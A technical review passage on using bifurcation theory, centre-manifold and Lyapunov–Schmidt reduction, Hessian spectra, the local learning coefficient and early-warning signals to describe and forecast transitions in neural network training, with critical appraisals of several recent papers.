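The list leaves out the Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to a cycle, because gradient flow on a fixed loss cannot have one. As Crawford explains, a Hopf bifurcation requires a pair of complex-conjugate eigenvalues to reach the imaginary axis, but the Hessian is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real. The flow also cannot cycle, because the loss falls whenever the state moves, so the state can never return to where it started.

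Finite steps make a flip bifurcation possible at the stability limit λ = 2/η, where the factor 1 − ηλ reaches −1. The sign of the flip's cubic coefficient determines whether the oscillation settles at a small size. For plain gradient descent on one loss, 1 − ηλ is always real, so a fixed point still cannot undergo a Hopf bifurcation.

Training with competing losses is different. Suppose one learner controls x and another controls y, and each follows the gradient of its own loss:

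L₁ = −μx²/2 + xy + x⁴/4 + x²y²/2

L₂ = −μy²/2 − xy + y⁴/4 + x²y²/2

The term xy has opposite signs in the two losses, so a change in xy that helps one learner hurts the other. The eigenvalues at the origin are μ ± i. The learners spiral in to the origin when μ is negative and end up circling it at distance √μ when μ is positive. Researchers who train one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones also work with two losses, so they cannot rule out cycles by appealing to a symmetric Hessian.

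### Finding the fixed points without the motion

Often we only want to know which fixed points exist for each value of the control parameter, and Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction finds them with less work than computing a centre manifold. It begins with the same split into critical and other directions, but then sets all the velocities to zero. The linearised equations are invertible in the other directions, so the implicit function theorem lets us solve for the fast variables in terms of the slow ones. Substituting this solution into the remaining equations leaves one equation for each critical direction. The solutions of these equations correspond one to one with the fixed points of the full system near the bifurcation.

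The worked example used this method to find its exact fixed points. Setting dy/dt to zero gave y = x², and substituting this left mx + x³ − x⁵ = 0. The method gives no speeds, so it cannot predict how long a transition takes. When a loss has positive curvature in all the fast variables, the method amounts to minimising the loss over those variables at each value of x. The resulting reduced loss shows which fixed points are stable near the bifurcation.

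Gupta, Bizyaeva and Banavar (2024), in *Estimates on the domain of validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt reduction*, consider it often more suitable than centre manifold reduction for large networks, where the surface is hard to calculate. They also addressed its main weakness, which is that the standard theorem holds only in a neighbourhood of unknown size, and derived a first lower bound on that size. Gupta, Banavar and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Explicit Second-Order Bounds on the Domain of Validity for Lyapunov-Schmidt Reduction*, derived another from second derivatives. With r the distance in the slow variables and control parameter, and R the distance in the fast variables, the reduction is valid if

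K₁r²/2 + K₂rR + K₃R²/2 < R/M − Nr and K₂r + K₃R < 1/M

Here K₁ bounds the second derivatives of the fast equations with respect to the slow variables and control parameter, K₂ bounds the mixed derivatives, taken once in that group and once in the fast variables, and K₃ bounds the second derivatives with respect to the fast variables. N measures how strongly the control parameter directly affects the fast variables. For a loss whose fast directions all attract, M is 1 divided by the smallest curvature among those directions.

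In the worked example, M = 1, K₁ = 2 and the other constants are zero, so the conditions reduce to r² < R. We can meet this for any r by choosing R large enough, which confirms that the reduction holds at any distance. In most systems, the conditions are harder to meet. If a fast direction has a curvature of only 0.001, M is at least 1,000, and the certified region can be very small. The true region may be larger, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The bound also does not always improve on the earlier one, as the 2026 paper proves that the new region lies inside the old one for a class of recurrent networks with regular connections.

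### A network whose activation becomes nonlinear

Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, applied Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction to a two-layer network with d inputs, n hidden units and one output. The output weights are fixed, so the state consists of the nd weights in the first layer. Each hidden unit turns its summed input z into (1 − p)z + p tanh(z), which makes the network linear at p = 0 and an ordinary tanh network at p = 1. Alexander varied the control parameter p to see how the landscape changes, and p stays constant during training.

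At p = 0 the output depends on only d combinations of the nd weights, so the loss is flat in the other (n − 1)d directions. Weight decay of strength β gives each of these directions a curvature of β. Alexander proved both facts in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Alexander argues that as p rises, the nonlinearity reduces the smallest curvature until it reaches zero at a critical value p*. With 5 inputs, 10 hidden units and β = 0.004, the numerical calculation gave a p* of about 0.72.

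The abstract part of the paper is standard and sound. If a known fixed point persists as p changes and one curvature crosses zero at nonzero speed, the reduced equation generically has a transcritical bifurcation, or a pitchfork if there is a reflection symmetry. Alexander found a quadratic coefficient of only −0.0028 in the 10-unit network and called the bifurcation a near-pitchfork. The coefficient is this small because tanh has no quadratic term around zero.

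Alexander also reports that p* grows in proportion to βn. In a wide network each unit needs only a small weight, so its input stays in the range where tanh is almost linear. Above a certain width p* would exceed 1, and the landscape would never reorganise. This would agree with the known behaviour of very wide networks, which train almost as if they were linear in their weights.

The results specific to this network need more caution than the abstract reduction. The proof of Proposition 7.2, on identical hidden units, contradicts itself. In it, weight changes that cancel across the units leave the output unchanged, yet the loss has positive curvature along those changes. If the output doesn't change, neither does the loss, so the curvature must be zero.

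The width law has a separate problem in its formula for how fast the smallest curvature falls as p rises from zero. Alexander derives this formula by evaluating a matrix along the flat directions, but the result there is exactly zero. The only remaining first-order term is proportional to the network's remaining error, and Alexander had dropped it as negligible. By a rough estimate, this term also shrinks as 1/n, so p* may well rise with width, but the published argument does not show this.

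The reported numbers are inconsistent, so they do not settle the matter. The main text describes values of p* that lie on a straight line through the origin for widths from 3 to 100, with β = 0.01. The appendix uses β = 0.004 and reports crossings up to width 15 but none at 20 or above. There, p* rises from 0.37 at width 3 to 0.99 at width 15, which is not proportional because p* grows less than threefold while the width grows fivefold.

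It is also unclear whether the near-pitchfork is gradual or abrupt. Alexander obtained a cubic coefficient of 0.622 from the fourth derivative of the loss along a straight line, which would make it gradual. That calculation omits the correction for the fast directions, the same mistake as setting y to zero in the worked example. The next smallest curvature at the crossing was only about 0.0006, so a mixed third derivative of just over 0.011 in that one direction would make the coefficient negative and the near-pitchfork abrupt.

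In the narrower networks, the optimiser that Alexander used to follow the fixed point jumped to a new minimum soon after the crossing. Alexander took this as evidence for the pitchfork, but the jump could happen with either version. Calculating the missing correction would be a better test, and it would be easy because the Hessian of the 10-unit network is only 50 by 50.

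## Checking that slow directions can be separated from the rest

A centre manifold calculation simplifies a system only if few directions are critical and all the others are clearly faster. The worked example met this condition, with one slow weight and one fast one. Trained networks rarely meet it, because most of their Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero and their equally good minima form surfaces in weight space.

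### A gap at the wrong end

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) describes the usual shape of the Hessian spectrum. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues are large and positive, and the rest are small. One of the paper's networks, which classified handwritten digits, had roughly 90,000 weights and ten large eigenvalues.

This spectral gap is in the wrong place for reducing gradient flow. Disturbances decay at a rate equal to the curvature, so the ten steep directions are the fast ones, and eliminating them would leave almost 90,000 variables. A useful reduction requires a second gap, between a few eigenvalues nearest zero and the rest of the bulk, and the division of the spectrum into steep directions and bulk does not imply one. The gap at the top does help at the stability limit 2/η, where the steepest directions are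 the critical ones.

### Slow directions and flat ones

In the two-weight network, a zero eigenvalue can mean either slow motion or no motion. With weight decay of strength β = s, the origin has zero curvature along a = b, but the loss rises along that line as the fourth power of the distance, so a displaced state returns slowly. The pitchfork takes place along this slow direction. Without weight decay, every minimum on the curve ab = s has one zero eigenvalue, in the direction along the curve. The loss is constant along the curve, so gradient flow does not move a state that is on it.

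Large networks have many flat directions. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so each active hidden unit contributes at least one flat direction, and surplus weights add more.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, studied a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits. They calculated how a slight change to each starting weight would alter the final weights. Training left the change almost the same in about 3,000 directions in weight space, magnified it in about 500 others and shrank it in about 750.

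A very slow direction would also look untouched in a short run, so Belrose and Scherlis checked the outputs too. Changes in the 3,000 directions had almost no effect on predictions for new digits, but they did affect predictions for white noise and for images with inverted colours. A direction can therefore be flat for the training data and still matter for other inputs. Training confined to the untouched directions failed unless Belrose and Scherlis allowed around 4,000 dimensions. Training in the remaining directions worked as well as normal training, but there were well over a thousand of them.

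Where the weights sit along a flat direction can also affect later training. Moving along the curve ab = 1 from (a, b) = (1, 1) to (2, ½) raises the sharpness from 2 to 4.25, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 1 to about 0.47.

### The tiny-subspace claim and its test

Gur-Ari and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the steep directions, suggesting that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors, now usually called the dominant subspace. This space changed little after about 100 steps. A small step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, so a step that used only the part of the gradient in the dominant subspace should have worked nearly as well as a full one.

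Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in 2024, and Belrose and Scherlis call the result a cautionary tale. They trained networks normally until the dominant part made up more than 95 per cent of the gradient's length, on a running average. They then continued each run in two ways, keeping either only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace or only the part outside it. They recalculated the subspace at every step.

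The dominant-only version stopped lowering the training loss. The version without the dominant part did as well as normal training, even though it discarded most of every update. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when a convolutional network was at about 53 per cent training accuracy on 5,000 images and a transformer was at about 69 per cent on 1,000 sentences.

Song, Ahn and Yun explain the alignment by picturing the loss as a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 across the valley and 1 along it, and the noise of small batches has pushed the state 0.01 away from the floor, at a distance of 1 from the lowest point. The gradient is then 10 across and 1 along, so 99 per cent of its squared length points across the valley. But moving across the valley can reduce the loss by only 0.05, while moving along the floor can reduce it by 0.5, and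 the next batch will push the state off the floor again. The alignment disappeared when they switched to the full training set, which removes this noise, and came back when they returned to small batches.

Later work supports this picture. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which each kind of restricted update lowers the expected loss, which explains how an update along most of the gradient can fail to lower it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their weights. According to *BSFA* (2025), the dominant part mainly affects stability and the rest mainly affects speed. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without the dominant part from the first step often matched normal training,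 but many diverged at larger learning rates.

A reduction should therefore eliminate the dominant subspace, since the learning happens in the bulk. These experiments do not measure how many variables the learning needs. A few combinations of bulk directions could still be enough, but we will not find them among the top eigenvectors of the Hessian.

### Low-dimensional paths in small transformers

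Another way to look for such combinations is to record the weights during training and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, did this for attention-only transformers that add marked numbers in a sequence and give the remainder after division by 8 or 16. Each weight matrix has 16,384 entries, but three or four components (five for some matrices) captured 90 per cent of the variance of its path. Xu calls the space they span an execution manifold. The number of components was similar across random seeds, but their directions differed, and the pattern did not hold when the network also had feedforward layers.

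In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) studied transformers with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97. For each attention matrix taken separately, a single component captured 68 to 83 per cent of the variance of the weights' path. To represent the attention weights of the whole network, Xu combined two components per matrix, which gives 16 dimensions for two layers and 24 for three.

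Such percentages can arise without a low-dimensional law. A long random walk in a space of very many dimensions has no such law, yet its first component captures 6/π², or 61 per cent, of the variance, and its first six capture 90 per cent. Xu found that the variance in the grokking runs was at least five standard deviations more concentrated than in a random walk, so the paths do have structure that a random walk lacks. But this does not establish a closed law, for three reasons.

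Principal component analysis can discard small movements that decide the outcome. For points spread evenly between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 on the curve y = x² from the worked example, the first principal component is the x direction and captures 99.7 per cent of the variance. Keeping only that component means setting y to zero, the shortcut that gave the wrong type of transition.

A single run also cannot test closure, because any path that never crosses itself can be described by one number, the distance travelled so far. Testing closure requires checking whether that number still determines the motion after a different start. Suppose dx/dt = 100y and dy/dt = y. Starting from x = 0, the path is a straight line whether y starts at 0.001 or 0.002, so one component captures all the variance in each run. But at x = 0 the second run moves twice as fast, so x alone does not determine the motion.

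The components are also fitted to the completed training path. To forecast a transition, we would need to know beforehand both the components and the equation that governs motion along them.

Xu also argued that the subspace is approximately invariant, meaning that training does not push the weights out of it. To test this, Xu took two gradient steps in both orders and compared the end points. The difference between them was almost entirely perpendicular to the subspace. But a random vector would be too, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions it has only about 1 per cent of its length in any given 24 dimensions. Invariance also requires the weights to stay in the subspace, and a perpendicular displacement takes them out of it. A better test would start training inside the subspace and check whether the updates stay there.

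Xu's intervention comes closer to this. After step 500, Xu kept only the part of each gradient inside a 16-dimensional subspace fitted to an earlier run, and none of 12 runs generalised, so motion outside the subspace was necessary. Random subspaces of the same size also prevented generalisation, so the result is little evidence about these particular directions. Shrinking the gradient outside the fitted subspace, rather than removing it, delayed generalisation, while doing the same with a random subspace had little effect. The optimiser may explain some of this difference. Using a random subspace shrinks the gradient roughly uniformly, and the optimiser largely cancels uniform shrinkage because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient.

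None of this rules out a curved surface of low dimension, like the one in the worked example.

### Following the drift along a surface of minima

If the flat directions form a smooth surface and all the others are steep, the surface can serve as a slow manifold. The state falls onto it quickly and then drifts along it under some weaker influence, and the reduction describes only this drift.

In the two-weight network, this weaker influence can be a little weight decay. Let D = a² − b², which measures how unbalanced the weights are. Gradient flow gives exactly

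dD/dt = −2βD

With s = 1 and β = 0.001, a network that starts with weights 2 and ½ takes about 350 units of time to halve D. Disturbances away from the curve decay at a rate of at least about 2, a thousand times faster than the drift. The output barely changes during the drift, but the sharpness falls from 4.25 towards 2.

Noise can also cause drift. Let y be the position along a valley floor, h(y) the curvature across it, and v the average squared distance from the floor. The loss across the valley averages h(y)v/2, so the average gradient along the floor gains a term and the drift is

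dy/dt = −h′(y)v/2

The state moves towards places where the valley is wider. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* uses this kind of averaging to explain why small batches lower sharpness. In this account, motion in the dominant subspace does little to lower the loss directly but steers the slow drift, which is a different role from the one Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed. Regular oscillation across the valley at large learning rates has a similar effect.

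The method removes only the steep directions, so the reduced system has as many variables as the surface of minima has dimensions. In a network like that of Belrose and Scherlis, this could be thousands. A short description then requires additional structure, such as a symmetry that gives the drift a simple law. The method also fails where surfaces of minima cross. If the two-weight network has to learn to multiply by zero, its minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0. They meet at the origin, where the curvature is zero in every direction, so there is no steep direction to remove.

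### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory was developed to handle such crossings. It is a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It measures how degenerate a minimum is (how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss) rather than looking for an equation of motion.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this measure by volume. Around a minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

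V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, usually 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A lower λ means a more degenerate minimum, which the theory treats as a simpler solution.

If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ = d/2. It is 1 for the loss x² + y², but only ¼ for x²y⁴. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic direction adds ¼ and each flat direction adds 0. The coefficient can therefore distinguish the two cases even though both Hessians have one positive eigenvalue and one zero. For the two-weight network, λ is ½ on the curve ab = s and ¾ at the origin with β = s.

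Nobody can calculate this volume exactly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They let the weights wander near w* under noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards w*, and record the average loss. With n training examples, the estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

Estimates of the coefficient were accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true value is known. They can be less reliable elsewhere. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at some very degenerate points, although the coefficient is always positive. The order of the points was still correct.

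### Stages in two kinds of network

The toy model shows the theory's predictions most clearly because Chen and colleagues could calculate the coefficients exactly. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes two more weights and one bias, so λ rises by 3/2. The formula nL + λ log n then predicts that the hexagon will take over at about n = 445. Including smaller terms moves the prediction to about 600, and sampling from the distribution over weights showed the change between 600 and 700.

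This is a successful quantitative forecast, but n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. In ordinary training, Chen and colleagues never saw the network go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They started 400 runs from random samples of the distribution and found that the loss plateaued at values belonging to known critical points, so the two processes share the same landscape. However, they state that the transitions in the two processes need not be related. One shape can overtake another in probability even if a barrier keeps gradient descent from moving between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states more generally that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which updates a probability distribution over weights, but does not apply directly to gradient descent.

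Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the coefficient without such a prediction. They estimated it throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about three million weights. Wherever the smoothed curve of estimates levelled off, they placed a boundary between stages. They then looked for changes in the network that matched the stages:

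| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The network learned which word tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous word formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The method also found stages in the training of a smaller transformer that fits linear relationships to examples in its input. Hessian statistics did not show the boundaries between these stages as clearly. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

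The match is informative because the coefficient is computed without knowing which circuits to look for. However, it was found after the run, with measures chosen to suit each network. Hoogland and colleagues use the word "drives" in their title but leave establishing a causal link to future work. Their results also do not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which each transition lowers the loss and raises the coefficient. In the language model, the coefficient fell while the previous-word heads formed, and they cannot fully explain why.

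*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaced the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The agent had to reach a piece of cheese in a grid, and in about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner. During training, the agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell and the coefficient rose sharply at each change.

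### Stage boundaries and equations of motion

We can use a normal form to predict how fast a reduced variable will move and where it will go next, but we can't get either from the local learning coefficient. For example, the losses x⁴ and 100x⁴ both have a coefficient of ¼, but gradient flow is a hundred times faster on the second. The coefficient is useful partly because it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. But it can't determine the speed of gradient descent, because that speed depends on the choice of variables.

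The two tools also apply at different points. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum, but many plateaus in training lie near saddles. In the worked example at m = 0, the centre manifold calculation works at the origin even though the origin is not a minimum. Researchers apply the estimator throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values when the pull towards w* was strong enough. However, the volume formula does not guarantee that values estimated away from a minimum have their usual meaning.

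The coefficient is more useful when we do not know what to track. It can show that something in the network has changed and roughly when, and a researcher can then look for the circuit responsible. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that the coefficient also follows the onset of generalisation in grokking. Forecasting the next change would also require a rule for how the coefficient, or the circuit behind it, evolves over training steps.

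### A checklist

These checks apply to any claim that a few slow variables describe part of a training run.

1. Locate the fixed point or surface of fixed points, and confirm that the full gradient is close to zero there. A plateau in the loss is not sufficient evidence.
2. Compute the eigenvalues closest to the stability limit. For gradient flow these are the ones near zero, which routines that return only the largest eigenvalues will miss.
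3. Move a finite distance along each near-zero direction. If the loss and the outputs stay the same, the direction is flat. Repeat this on unusual inputs if behaviour there matters.
4. Compare the slowest remaining rates. If the next mode decays ten times as fast as the slow one, it shrinks to less than 0.01 per cent while the slow one changes by a factor of e. If it decays only twice as fast, 14 per cent is left, and both modes belong in the reduction.
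5. Push the weights off the proposed surface. They should return before the slow variable has moved far.
6. Start runs with equal values of the reduced variables but different values of everything else. If they soon diverge in the reduced variables, the description is not closed.
7. If the variables come from principal components, compare them with a random walk, fit them on the early part of a run, and test them on the later part and on new seeds.
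8. If no gap exists, check whether the surface of minima is smooth and steep on all sides. If it is, derive the drift along it. If it is not, use the local learning coefficient to look for stage boundaries, and do not present them as a forecast.

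## Predicting the time of a transition and testing the prediction

A normal form gives the speed of the slow variable at each of its values. Adding up the time the variable spends at each value gives the time of the transition. The result is a forecast if the coefficients and the starting value come from measurements made before the transition.

### From a normal form to a time

The two-weight network with weight decay of strength β has the loss

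L = (ab − s)²/2 + β(a² + b²)/2

Let z = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Near the origin, v decays at rate s + β. Once v is negligible, the gradient flow is

dz/dt = (s − β)z − z³/2

This is the gradual pitchfork found earlier, with ab = z²/2. As before, the network learns nothing if s is below β. If s is above β, the product rises along an S-shaped curve to s − β. With p for the starting value of z²/2, it reaches half its final height at

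t = ln((s − β)/p − 1) / (2(s − β))

The table gives this time for β = 0.1 and a starting z² of 0.0001, which means two weights of about 0.007.

| s | Time to half-height | Time if s is really 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| 0.11 | 265 | 190 |
| 0.05 | never | never |

Near the threshold, the forecast depends heavily on the distance s − β and much less on the starting point. At s = 0.11, doubling p only shortens the time from 265 to 230. Exactly at the threshold, z shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, as *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* derived for linear networks with one hidden layer. From the same starting point, z² takes 10,000 units of time to halve there, compared with 7 at s = 0.05. Close to the threshold, an observer of a run of ordinary length could not tell whether the transition would happen later or not at all.

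The formula works at s = 1 even though z grows at rate 0.9 and v decays at rate 1.1, which leaves hardly any spectral gap. It works because the equation along the line a = b is exact. If the weights start unequal, the forecast should use their sum rather than their product, which may be negative at first.

### Escape, passage, drift and noise

Near a saddle, dz/dt = rz, so z takes a time ln(z₁/z₀)/r to grow from z₀ to z₁, the same logarithmic dependence as in the marble example. If z₀ comes from a bell curve centred on zero, the times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1/r, however small the starting weights are. Measuring z₀ at the start of a run removes this scatter.

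The time to pass a vanished fold follows a different law and is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the distance past the fold. If x is the position relative to the slowest point, then dx/dt = d + x². Crossing a short interval dx takes a time dx/(d + x²), and integrating this from far on one side to far on the other gives a total of π/√d. The state spends half of this time between −√d and √d, so its exact starting point hardly matters. If the quadratic term has a coefficient k, the time becomes π/√(kd).

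The predicted passage time is accurate for the three-weight network. With s = 1 and three equal weights c, the motion is dc/dt = c² − c⁵ − βc, and the trained state disappears in a fold at β ≈ 0.4725. Expanding around the fold gives k = 1.5 and d = 0.63Δ, where Δ is the amount by which β exceeds its value at the fold. For Δ = 0.001, the predicted passage time is 102. Integrating the full equation from c = 1 down to c = 0.3 gives about 100.

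*A ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for the activity of a recurrent network near a vanished fold. The network's state starts in the middle of the slow region, so the passage takes half as long, π/(2√d). This time is the delay before the network switches its output, not the length of a plateau in training. To produce a delay of length T, training has to reduce d to roughly 1/T².

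If the control parameter, which has been fixed so far, instead drifts slowly through a pitchfork, the jump happens after the parameter has passed the bifurcation point. Suppose a small displacement z follows dz/dt = μz, and μ rises at rate ρ from −m. The logarithm of z then changes by (μ² − m²)/(2ρ), so z returns to its starting size only when μ reaches +m. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00007 by the time μ crosses zero, and takes another 100 time units to return to 0.01.

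Noise shortens the delay because it stops the displacement from shrinking so far. If noise holds z at 0.001 when μ crosses zero, z needs to grow only tenfold, which happens by μ = √(2ρ ln 10) ≈ 0.068, 68 units after the crossing. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies this theory to sharpness that rises slowly past the stability limit, and finds that the delay without noise is of order 1/ρ steps. With fixed noise and a slow enough sweep, the state may leave at the limit or before it. At a fold the delay is shorter because no fixed point remains nearby. Rescaling time by ρ^(−1/3) removes ρ from the equation, so the jump comes about 2.34ρ^(−1/3) units after the crossing, or 23 units for ρ = 0.001.

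Noise can also push a state out of a stable valley while every parameter stays constant. The chance of finding the state at the top of the barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height ΔL divided by the noise intensity D. The mean escape time, known as Kramers' formula, is

T = 2π/√(λ₁λ₂) × exp(ΔL/D)

where λ₁ is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and λ₂ the size of the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. Farid simulated particles in the double well (q² − 1)²/4, whose barrier is 0.25, and recovered a barrier of 0.23 from the escape times. For this well, T is about 660 at D = 0.05 and about 98,000 at D = 0.025.

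The mean escape time T is a poor predictor of when a single run will escape, and even a perfect model could forecast only the probabilities. Escape times approximately follow an exponential distribution, so about one run in twenty escapes before 0.05T and another one in twenty takes longer than 3T.

### Critical slowing down as a warning

All these formulas need an equation, but critical slowing down is a warning sign that can be detected without one. As a stable state approaches a bifurcation, the rate k at which it recovers from disturbances falls towards zero. This changes the fluctuations that random noise causes around the state. Their variance is D/k, and values one unit of time apart have a correlation of e^(−k). When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

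*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) notes that researchers have looked for these signs before ecosystem changes, climate shifts and epileptic seizures. But the signs and the jumps do not always occur together. Noise can push a state over a barrier while k stays constant, which leaves no trend to detect. In a saddle escape, no stable state is losing its stability. A supercritical pitchfork produces all the signs, although the state then changes only gradually. The variance also rises when the noise grows, as it does in training whenever an engineer reduces the batch size.

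Early warning signals have a mixed record in ecology and climate. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measured the trade-off between missed transitions and false alarms. In its simulations, a variance threshold low enough to catch 90 per cent of the approaching transitions also gave false alarms in 49 per cent of the stable systems. If one system in ten is approaching a transition, about 17 per cent of the alarms at that threshold are correct.

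Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a further bias, which arises because researchers often study historical records of systems they know collapsed. They simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and found that selecting the runs that had tipped made common warning statistics give more false positives. A chance escape ends with a large, sustained excursion, which looks like rising variance and correlation. How often past collapses showed a warning is therefore a poor guide to how likely a collapse is after a warning.

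Early-warning methods have also had problems with real data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that this signal did not give actionable warning of honey bee colony collapse. It cites earlier studies that reported false predictions of abrupt sea ice loss and limited success with lake data.

The best test on neural network training so far concerns loss spikes. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained transformers on modular addition. They chose warning thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on another. An estimate of the dimension of the recent loss history warned of 22 of 23 spikes. A much simpler measure, which they call roughness, warned of all 23. Each produced 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 evaluated updates.

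Roughness is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss, divided by the standard deviation of the logarithm. For a series without a trend, its square is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring values. A warning at low roughness in such a series therefore indicates high correlation, the classic sign of critical slowing down. But a steady trend in the loss also lowers roughness, so the result does not establish that a recovery rate fell. Measuring how fast the network recovers from a small push would distinguish the two explanations.

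Evidence for slowing down before grokking is weaker. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) fitted a power law in which the time left before generalisation is proportional to the gap between an entropy measure and its critical value, raised to the power 1.65. The paper describes this as consistent with critical slowing down, but an exponent above 1 means that the gap closes faster as generalisation approaches. The fit also used only runs that generalised, and it explained about 54 per cent of the variance in the remaining time. The reported warning of about 12,000 steps is counted from when the prediction error first drops below 20 per cent, but nobody can know that error until generalisation has happened.

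Another approach is to measure the distance to a bifurcation directly. Yang fitted a cluster model to a network's activations, tracked the model's distance from its critical point, and then disturbed the training. In the gradual cases, this distance diverged from that of an undisturbed run about eight epochs before cluster quality did. Yang used one run per condition and set the thresholds afterwards. An early divergence preceded an improvement in one case and a decline in another, so it signalled a change but not its direction.

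### Telling a forecast from a fit

A fit chooses its coefficients after the event, and a forecast fixes them before it. The two can look alike on a graph. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. On a task that turns commands into actions, this measure rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised. Xu then fitted the lead time, in steps, to the step t at which the network generalised:

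lead = 0.149 t^1.18

The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), but the formula depends on t, the quantity to be predicted. The lead is t minus the step of the warning, so t appears on both sides of the equation, which helps produce a close fit when t varies widely. If the warning comes at step 2,000, solving for t gives two answers, about 8,000 and about 24,000. For a run that generalises at step 115,000, like Xu's slowest, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training.

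Escape times can also vary with the learning rate as predicted even when the slope does not match the calculated barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate and found that the logarithm of the escape time from a trapped state was almost exactly linear in the inverse of the learning rate, as Kramers' formula predicts. The slope implied a barrier of 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 that they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the other directions in weight space. In the standard formula, however, the curvatures in those directions multiply the escape time without changing the slope. An incorrect conversion from learning rate to noise intensity would change the slope, so a good next step would be to measure the noise along the escape path separately. Without that measurement, we cannot predict the escape time from the calculated barrier.

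### Tests for a reduced model

A reduced model should reproduce the whole trajectory of its variables, because many S-shaped curves reach half their height at the same time and one correct time is therefore weak evidence. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* compared its predicted curves with simulations that started from small random weights, which do not meet the theory's special starting conditions, and found reasonable agreement. A nonlinear network on the same task behaved similarly, although the paper warns that this probably depends on the problem. Hazelden and Shea-Brown compared predicted and observed changes in the loss at separate checkpoints. The predictions were close at most checkpoints, which supports the local equation but does not test whether its errors build up over time.

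The transition should also still occur when training can change only the reduced variables. In the two-weight network, forcing a and b to stay equal leaves the forecast unchanged. In experiments by Song, Ahn and Yun, the dominant subspace failed this test because training inside it stopped lowering the loss. The restriction has to follow the curved surface, because in the earlier example with y = x², holding y at zero would make a correct reduction fail the test.

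Forecasts on held-out runs are a stricter test, because the coefficients have to be ready beforehand. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small transformers and used the time at which one component formed to forecast when each network would learn to copy repeated sequences. Howe calibrated the forecasts on 15 runs and tested them on another 15. The forecast intervals had a median width of 300 steps, and all 15 events fell inside them. Howe then publicly committed to the forecasting rule before training networks in two new configurations, where the intervals contained 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 events. Howe also measured false alarms by training networks that could not acquire the ability, which avoids the bias that Boettiger and Hastings described.

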